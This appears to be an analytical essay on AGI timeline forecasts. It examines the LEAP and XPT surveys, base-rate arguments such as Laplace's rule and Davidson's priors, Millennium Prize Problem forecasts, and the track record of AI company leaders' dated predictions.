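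Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). Expecting Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote is not the same as giving him a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely would apparently have to answer 100%.

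The scoring rule determines whether she should. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that LEAP scores these answers by squared error. Under that rule, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible results. For the volcano, this is 51% × 100 + 49% × 0 = 51, the same as her probability. The institute's original reading would therefore have been right if panelists in 2030 were certain to vote unanimously and correctly, and if everyone had worked out the best answer.

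A panel judging AI progress is unlikely to be unanimous. If a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, her best answer is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%. Someone with the same expectations about the vote who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Few panelists probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Some answers are probably plain probabilities and others predicted vote shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

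Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended the general approach. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute needs something like a vote to score the forecasts. He added that even a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say.

titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A panelist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or may simply expect colleagues to vote at random. titotal recommended asking for the plain probability as well.

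The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's results, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But the institute had used the 23% to show how far experts disagree with company leaders, and it is poor evidence of that.

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher. Bouchard called this nearly AGI and worried it would pull everyone's answers upwards. One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the "best match" could also cover slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario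 had already happened.

The software part of that scenario looks much less extreme since METR's result for Mythos, because a model that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time is probably close to completing half of eight-hour tasks. Still, intelligent people read the same page and disagreed about whether it described the present or something close to AGI. Forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be disagreeing in the same way.

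### What company leaders mean

Most leaders have described something at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. Amodei describes "powerful AI", and Hassabis describes AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In March 2025 Amodei's company, Anthropic, told the US government that it expected systems to match "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" by 2027. Elon Musk has predicted AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. Murphy and colleagues describe the leaders as warning of "imminent artificial superintelligence", which would be far more capable than a strong professional.

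OpenAI's definition is looser. Its 2018 charter, as quoted in METR's summary of AGI definitions, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" is easier to satisfy than LEAP's "every". The same summary describes a 2023 Google DeepMind framework with five levels of AGI, in which ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as "Emerging AGI". Greg Brockman says that AGI is here, and a LEAP panelist who says 2050 could still agree with him completely about what today's models can do.

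That can't be true of Amodei or Hassabis, whose targets are too high. Their definitions do leave out LEAP's other conditions, which are commercial sale, a cost limit and the agreement of most panelists. A company might build such a system in 2028 and find it too expensive or too dangerous to sell, and the panel might then argue about it for several years. But these conditions would have to add about two decades of delay to explain the whole difference.

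### How much of the gap remains

The XPT's superforecasters and experts answered identical questions, so different wording can't have created the gap between them. The wording could still have contributed if the superforecasters read the conditions more strictly, after years of being scored on questions where the exact wording mattered. However, they were also more sceptical on the Bostrom question, which had few conditions to interpret, and on the growth question, which a published statistic would settle.

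When the XPT closed, Metaculus users gave a median of 2028 for a weaker set of tests than the XPT's and 2040 for a stricter set. Changing the tests therefore moved their date by twelve years, but the superforecasters' date of 2060 was still twenty years later than the Metaculus date for the stricter set. One XPT team noticed the discrepancy and disagreed with Metaculus users about AI rather than about the question's wording. It concluded that they were probably underestimating how hard it would be for one AI system to generalise across several tasks.

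The 2022 gap was real, but its size depended on the question. AI specialists' probabilities were about one and a half times the superforecasters' for AGI by 2070, more than twice as high for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, and four times as high for "transformative AI". The best single measure is probably the question on AGI by 2070, where superforecasters gave 13% and specialists 20%. Many more specialists answered it than the nine whose forecasts produced the fourteen-year figure, and it defined AGI as full substitution for human labour, which is close to what many people mean by the term. On that question, the two groups were much closer to each other than either was to the company leaders.

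## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

Forecasters who agree on what AGI means can still disagree about how often similar achievements occur. Superforecasters learn to start from the outside view, which for AI usually favours a late date. The argument has three premises: AGI belongs to a class of similar cases, such as the long-standing goals of scientific fields; few members of that class are achieved in any one year; and nothing known about AI, including how impressive the latest models are, justifies treating it differently from the rest of the class. If all three are true, AGI is unlikely in the next fifteen years.

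At least one XPT team divided along these lines. According to Hadshar, some members extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two, while others took "the long view" that AI had been around for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time.

### Seventy years without AGI

The simplest comparison is with AI research's own past. By convention, the field began at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating probabilities from such a record, asking how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

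Applying the rule means treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72.

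For a longer period, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 70 years without AGI, the chance of no AGI in the next 15 years is 71/86, or 83%, so the chance of AGI by 2041 is 17%. That chance reaches 50% in 2097.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out a serious flaw in this calculation. Applied in 1956, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. That is too optimistic for an ambitious research project, and the excess optimism carries over into the forecast for 2041.

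Davidson replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the first year. If that chance is 1/*g*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*g* + *n*), and the chance of no success in the next *m* years is (*g* + *n* − 1)/(*g* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *g* is 2. With Davidson's central choice of 1/300, the chance of no AGI by 2041 is 369/384, or 96%. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 4%, compared with 17% under Laplace's rule.

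The 70 years of failure contribute little to that low figure, because they reduce the yearly chance only from the first-trial probability of 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after seven decades. Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a chance much below 5% by 2036, and that anyone who goes lower must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start. The sceptical case therefore depends on the 1/300, which came from comparing AGI with other achievements.

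### Technologies, transformations and conjectures

Davidson took starting rates from several comparison classes. The table applies his formula to the main ones, counting 70 failed years up to 2026.

| Comparison class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2041 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 17% | 2097 |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 11% | 2145 |
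| The same technologies, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4% | 2395 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7% | 2225 or later |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | 2265 |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies most relevant, because building AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began. He lists 11 major scientific and technological successes that took a median of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031, close to the dates that company leaders name. But a list of successes leaves out every project that failed or is still unfinished. To correct for this, Davidson assumes in his conservative reading that such a field has only a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years, which corresponds to the first-trial probability of 1/300. A single comparison class can therefore give 2031, 2145 or 2395, depending on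 how the forecaster handles the missing failures.

Economic transformations are even harder to count. Davidson assumes there have been two. If they are spread over 10,000 years of farming and industry, the rate is 1 in 5,000 a year, and AGI looks very unlikely this century. Davidson instead assumes that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, which gives recent centuries much more weight and raises the limit to 1 in 130. He admits that very few past events, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

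The data on mathematical conjectures are better. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. But Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and considers this the least informative class.

He also checked that his method would not predict too many breakthroughs at once. If researchers are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expects fewer than one to arrive every 20 years on average, then the first-trial probability for each should be below about 1/100. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose a rate at least three times higher or lower.

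### Counting computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort. Only a few people worked on AI in 1960, so that year presumably had less chance of producing AGI than a year of research today. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years worked by AI researchers, and each trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In another, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far.

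In 2021, his central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power. The estimate based on researchers' work is higher than the one based on calendar years because AI research has grown unusually fast. The number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, while the US research workforce grew by about 4% a year over the long run.

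For computing power, Davidson starts with one dollar's worth in 1956. By 2020 computing had become about 100 billion times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on computing for its language model GPT-3. Together these changes amount to nearly 18 tenfold increases in computing power over 64 years. He expected computing to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. There would then be a little over three more tenfold increases if the largest system cost $100 million to train, and a little over six if it cost $100 billion.

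AI researchers had cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing power. Starting from the same 1/300 a year, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the cheaper system and 13% with the more expensive one.

The rest of the rise to 15% comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Some of these start counting only when computers became powerful enough to run something like a brain for a few weeks. The earlier decades of failure then hardly matter, because the machines of the time had no realistic chance of success.

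Davidson's overall estimate, which combined the different kinds of trial and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Even his most aggressive version, which measures trials by computing power and starts counting late, gives 28% by 2036.

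### How closely superforecasters followed base rates

If superforecasters simply applied a base rate in 2022, their probabilities should resemble the results of one of these calculations. The table compares the two, using superforecasters' answers to the XPT question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists and base rates calculated from 66 years without AGI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
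|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 11% | 29% | 54% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| XPT superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| XPT experts of all kinds | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The superforecasters gave AGI a lower chance than either calculation by 2030, and a higher one by 2100. Their medians imply a yearly chance of about 0.1% up to 2030, 1.1% from then until 2050, and 2.3% for the rest of the century. Under Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it, by contrast, the yearly chance falls with each failure. The superforecasters evidently thought AGI was still some way off but getting closer, which is a judgement about AI itself.

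The experts' medians imply yearly chances of 0.4%, 2.9% and 2.6% for the same periods, so the two groups' rates are nearly the same after 2050. These rates are approximate because the median for each date may come from a different person.

A base rate fits the superforecasters' answer in the follow-up survey much better. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 12%. This could be a coincidence, but they answered alone and without rewards, so they may well have relied more on a general sense that things like AGI are rare.

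By spring 2026, base rates explained even less. The answers of LEAP's superforecasters implied a more than 40% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with 25% from Laplace's rule and 6% from the 1/300 version. If a low base rate was lowering their forecasts, other evidence had already offset much of its effect.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters used base rates to answer a question about mathematics, and events later tested this approach. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each solution. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked forecasters for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

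One solution in 25 years is a rate of 1/25 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25). The table compares these results with those from two other ways of counting and with the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) and *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

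| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in the 25 years since the prize began | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution in about 700 years of work, counting each problem separately | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Six problems, each with a yearly chance of 1/170 | 8% | 17% | 42% |
| LEAP experts, median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The expert median almost exactly matched the simplest base rate for 2027 and 2030. The superforecasters' answers were similar, with a median of 20.5% for 2030. But the match is partly a coincidence, because the expert median combines very different forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many experts with low forecasts cited the single solution in 25 years, while most with high forecasts ignored base rates or argued that AI had made them irrelevant.

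Mayland, who also works on LEAP, rejected the rate of one in 25 years. He argued that the problems are much older than the prize and have existed for about 100 years on average. Seven problems at 100 years each give the 700 years in the table, and a much lower chance. Yet his forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's, because he gave more weight than his colleagues did to evidence about AI. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland also expected very powerful AI by 2040.

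His 2% forecast for 2027 had a different cause. The Clay institute awards a prize only if a solution was published in a suitable outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. For a prize in 2027, a solution would therefore have needed to be published by the end of 2025. Perelman's prize came more than seven years after his proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems. Software has checked every step of the proof, so it is correct. Seventeen months before the announcement, the institute's president had said that AI was "very far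 away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

LEAP's question has not yet resolved, however. Under its rule, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the answer is "No" unless there are credible reports by the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI assistance have found one. Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI."

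The specialists would probably agree in this case. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The institute's position is less clear. On 4 December it called the announcement a moment of enormous historical importance but said that the proof also needs rigorous human understanding (Techkoll, *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse*, 2026). Formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

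LEAP's rule does not mention the prize, so the organisers could decide that a statement from the institute is enough. If they wait for an award, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "No", and low forecasts for that year will score well even though AI solved the problem in 2026. A journal could publish the proof in time for an award by 2030, but with a delay as long as Perelman's, the award would not come until about 2034.

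The base rate was a poor forecast of the mathematics. At one solution in 25 years, the chance of any solution between September 2025 and the end of November 2026 was about 5%, but there was at least one and there may have been two. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, was also announced in 2026 and that mathematicians were still checking it in late November. If that solution is correct, there were two in a period when the old rate implied only about a 1 in 800 chance of two.

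A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because one in five events with a 20% probability should happen. A "Yes" on the 2030 question will favour experts who said 50% over those who said 10% by a factor of five. It will not separate superforecasters from experts, because their medians were almost identical. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) were also cautious, with a median of December 2035 for AI solving a problem independently and a journal publishing the result.

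The Riemann proof counts more directly against the third premise, that nothing about AI justifies leaving the comparison class. The base rate measured how quickly human mathematicians solved such problems, so it became a poor guide once AI could do much of the work. Many of the panelists with low forecasts had doubted that current kinds of AI could make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs. Others had pointed out that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. That advantage doesn't extend to running a company or raising a child, so the failure of the base rate in mathematics doesn't mean that AGI will arrive as far ahead of the date its own base rate implies.

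### Updating from a base rate

Few defenders of the outside view would want forecasters to use only the base rate. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what this person, who knows nothing about ChatGPT or the Riemann proof, should believe about when AGI will arrive. He concedes that this leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving, which for some people is the most important kind. He notes that a base rate for the next iPhone's release date would be useless if Apple had already announced the date.

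The size of the update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2041 than if it were not. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24. Evidence that is six times as likely if AGI is coming by then raises the chance to 20%. To reach 50%, the evidence must be 24 times as likely, and to reach 90%, it must be 216 times as likely. Someone who starts from Laplace's 17% needs evidence only about five times as likely to reach 50%.

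Forecasters can therefore accept the same base rate and still disagree about AGI. For example, a forecaster who thinks systems able to prove famous theorems are much more likely to appear if AGI is near will raise their probability of AGI soon when such systems appear, while one who expects them decades before AGI in any case will hardly change their forecast. Davidson thought in 2021 that the distance between current systems and AGI should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that surveys of AI experts should raise it for later decades. Economic history is ambiguous, because US income per person has grown steadily for 150 years, but models based on much longer records of world output predict faster growth this century.

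An XPT team quoted by Hadshar reported that Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, combined Davidson's figures with expert surveys and an estimate based on the computing power of brains. Karnofsky's own forecast was about 50% by 2060, compared with 13% from Davidson's method.

### Whether the choice of class decides the answer

A more basic objection is that the outside view only appears neutral, because the forecaster's choice of class decides the result. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual summary of Davidson's method, called the method "useless" and argued that it makes no sense to speak of a clear "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability.

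In reply to a similar criticism, Davidson says the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years of effort, the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, provided both gave the same chance of AGI in the first century. So the assumption of identical trials probably does little harm, and the choice of what to count matters much more.

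If each year of work by one researcher counts as a separate trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 71% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this version, partly because it ignores the diminishing returns to research. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people who are interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI appears, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a typical member should expect AGI within that time. If the group grows as fast as the number of AI papers, it doubles in six or seven years, which would put the median year for AGI at about 2033.

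The argument for 2033 assumes that the person asking is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask, so few people would accept the date on that basis alone. Yet the argument uses no more knowledge of AI than Laplace's rule does, and its date is more than 60 years earlier. Davidson combines several weak comparisons instead of relying on one, which rules out some extreme forecasts but still leaves an eighteenfold range for 2036. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to judge whether progress depends mainly on time, researchers or computing power, which is already an inside-view judgement.

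## How much to trust what AI companies say

Much of the inside-view evidence about AI comes from the companies that build it. Their leaders know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, but they also gain when people believe them. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much to discount what the companies say. The leaders expect AGI about two decades earlier than the LEAP panel does, and heavy discounting could explain part of that gap.

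### Money, selection and a poor record

AI companies need billions of dollars to train the largest models, and an investor who expects AGI in 2028 will pay more for a share of a company than one who expects it in 2050. Predicting early dates also helps them hire, since ambitious researchers want to be where the important work will happen. 80,000 Hours lists the incentive to hype among the main weaknesses of company leaders' forecasts. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that companies make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing".

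Leaders could be completely honest and still be a biased sample, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company trying to build it. Dario Amodei described this process in a March 2025 public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thinks he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to believe that AI would keep improving across the board if developers used more computing power and data. They felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking the consequences seriously enough, and left to found Anthropic. A colleague who thought AGI was sixty years away would have had much less reason to join them.

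Selection also makes agreement among AI company leaders weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed researchers predict dates for AGI from 2027 to 2100, and the twenty who predict the earliest dates start companies. Those twenty will agree closely with one another even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2090.

This argument applies to people who set out to build AGI, and much less to AI researchers in general. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compared predictions by AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts of when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median robotics expert by 2065. The non-experts' dates were several decades earlier. Researchers who expected human-level AI that late probably didn't enter the field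 because they thought it was close.

The third reason for distrust, which XPT forecasters gave in 2022, is that earlier predictions failed. One team, which Hadshar quotes, mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI" that had come to nothing, citing the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that forecasters should be skeptical of all expert forecasts. A third team cited Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as evidence that AI forecasts tend to be too early, but stressed that this was not always so.

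Other XPT forecasters drew the opposite lesson. One team thought it might be wise to defer to Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra because they had long studied the subject. Another pointed out that progress on particular tasks had often come sooner than experts predicted. Kurzweil is also a poor example of a failed forecaster, since his best-known date for human-level AI is 2029, still three years away.

Studies of old predictions support some of this distrust. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. If forecasters in 1970 and in 2000 both say "twenty years", the number probably reflects habit more than knowledge of AI. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He concluded that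 the worst hype ran from 1956 to about 1973 and that later writers often exaggerate it.

So the past seventy years were not a continuous run of false alarms. Most of the predictions were also about the distant future, and the people who made them would face no consequences for being wrong. The AI company leaders' current dates are only a few years away, so everyone will soon be able to check them.

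### What insiders can see

The best reason to listen to AI companies is that they see their models first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its staff had been running training experiments on models of that class since at least July. By 7 August they had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An outsider forecasting in early August would have relied on older models.

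Insiders also see how people use the models at work, and the same OpenAI report includes previously private figures on this. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. One team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because attendance had fallen. This information would be useful to a forecaster, though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

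Panelists already treat some company statements as evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP experts who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem most often cited a hint from the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close. Most of the sceptics didn't mention the hint, and a few dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.

AI companies see their models' results before outsiders do, which helps most with short-term forecasts. Seeing a model two months early helps with a forecast for the next six months, but hardly at all with one for 2045. The companies' leaders expect AGI within two or three years, and early results are much more useful for forecasts over that period.

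AI companies' incentives are also mixed. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company that only wanted to attract money would be unlikely to ask for laws that restrict it, although warnings can also work as advertising because a dangerous product sounds powerful.

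A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it. Amodei had the same motives when he expected larger models to keep improving, and he was right. 80,000 Hours rates AI company leaders among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, although still too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will arrive later than they say, but perhaps by only a few years.

### Ten dated claims

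A few claims by company leaders had dates that have now passed or soon will. The list below contains prominent statements from 2024 to early 2026, by company leaders or in official publications, that specify both an ability and a time. Bold claims get more attention than cautious ones, so the list probably makes the companies look more reckless than a complete record would.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
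|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, wrong for the industry |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "We may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Undecidable because of "may" |
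| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due, probably late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields in two to four years | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | End of 2026 for the first part | Too cautious |
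| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk | AGI by the end of 2026 | December 2026 | Undecidable without a definition |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Amodei's claim about code is the most useful to examine because other people tried to check it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* a little over seven months after the prediction. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. A few teams had reached 90%. Counting every throwaway script might also have brought the company's figure close to 90%, but people don't usually include those when they talk about how much code someone has written.

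By then, Amodei was telling an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News articles repeated the first answer. Redwood Research concluded that readers should not put much trust in his off-the-cuff remarks, especially where he has a reason to exaggerate. It put more trust in precise statements in Anthropic's formal model reports, because the company has more ways to catch errors in them.

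The prediction soon proved largely accurate for Anthropic, according to Fortune (January 2026), which put AI's share of code at 20% to 40% in most other businesses. That month Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (another Fortune article, 2026). Anthropic's securities filing in October gave a lower figure of over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The two figures may count different things, but the lower one comes from a filing that could get the company into legal trouble if it were false.

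Amodei was right about the direction but too early about the date. He predicted three to six months, and the change at Anthropic took about ten. Redwood Research calculated that someone with its own, more sceptical view would have beaten him by "a little over 1 bit", which means they would have given what happened slightly more than twice the probability he did. It also doubted that the milestone was as important as it sounded, because AI can easily produce large amounts of low-value code. It guessed that engineers were getting less than twice as much done.

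Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, which is a few months away. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as impressive as the work of a Nobel Prize winner, but the forecast was for work at that level in most disciplines, and in January 2026 Amodei himself named 2027 to 2028 as the earliest dates. Powerful AI will probably arrive later than Anthropic forecast, though nobody can yet tell how much later.

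In the March 2025 interview, Amodei gave a more cautious forecast than his company's official one. He expected models at this level in "another two years, three years, maybe four years" and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. Leaders rarely attach a probability to their dates. He said that if he was wrong, people might spend ten years laughing at him.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces OpenAI's two research deadlines to Altman in October 2025. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first, for an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

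That definition is easy to satisfy, since it sets no success rate and allows people to help. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later measurements in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. The claim is fair, since a human intern also needs supervision, but no outsider decided whether OpenAI had met its goal.

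OpenAI made one forecast that was too pessimistic. In November 2025, it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A year later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A company that always exaggerated would not have made this mistake, which suggests that insiders can underestimate their own technology as well as overestimate it.

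Musk's two-year prediction from April 2024 is the clearest failure. In April 2026, the best AI models could reliably complete software tasks of only about an hour and a half, according to figures the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists that month. His later date, the end of 2026, will be harder to judge. OpenAI's president already considers AGI to be here, so Musk can cite that view whatever happens in the next few weeks.

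The delays on this list aren't long enough to explain the gap between the leaders and the panel. At Anthropic, AI took a little over twice as long to reach 90% of code as Amodei had predicted. Stretching Demis Hassabis's current forecast of two to three years by the same factor gives a date between 2031 and 2033, still about 15 years before the LEAP medians. One prediction is weak evidence for how much to correct, and Amodei thought coding was among the fields where AI was improving fastest, so delays elsewhere may be longer. Even so, a forecaster who says 2050 must think the leaders have misjudged what remains to be done, rather than just be allowing for their usual delays.

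### Whether working for an AI company makes people optimistic

If shares, salaries and enthusiastic colleagues distort judgement, ordinary employees of AI companies should expect faster progress than other experts do. LEAP's industry professionals did not forecast faster progress in the panel's first three waves. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between occupations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce 5%.

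The small excess over 5% is hard to interpret because many of the forecasts concern the same quantity in different years, so a difference on one tends to come with a difference on the others. The test is also weak. With about 70 people in each group, a comparison on a single forecast has roughly a one in five chance of detecting a difference as large as the average one between LEAP's experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the experts into smaller groups makes real differences harder to find. Across 68 forecasts, the test should still have detected a strong and consistent bias, but it could have missed a mild one.

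"Industry" is also a broad category in LEAP. Besides the 20 members from leading AI companies, it includes 21 with ties to other major developers or heavily funded AI firms, and 35 who joined through other routes, such as academic publications or referrals. Reweighting the answers can't correct for staff at the top labs who didn't take part because they held different views.

A second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), included people closer to the companies in question. Its respondents, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, were 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. The industry professionals came from the research and engineering staff of companies that develop or apply the most advanced models. The survey's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 were much like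 LEAP's.

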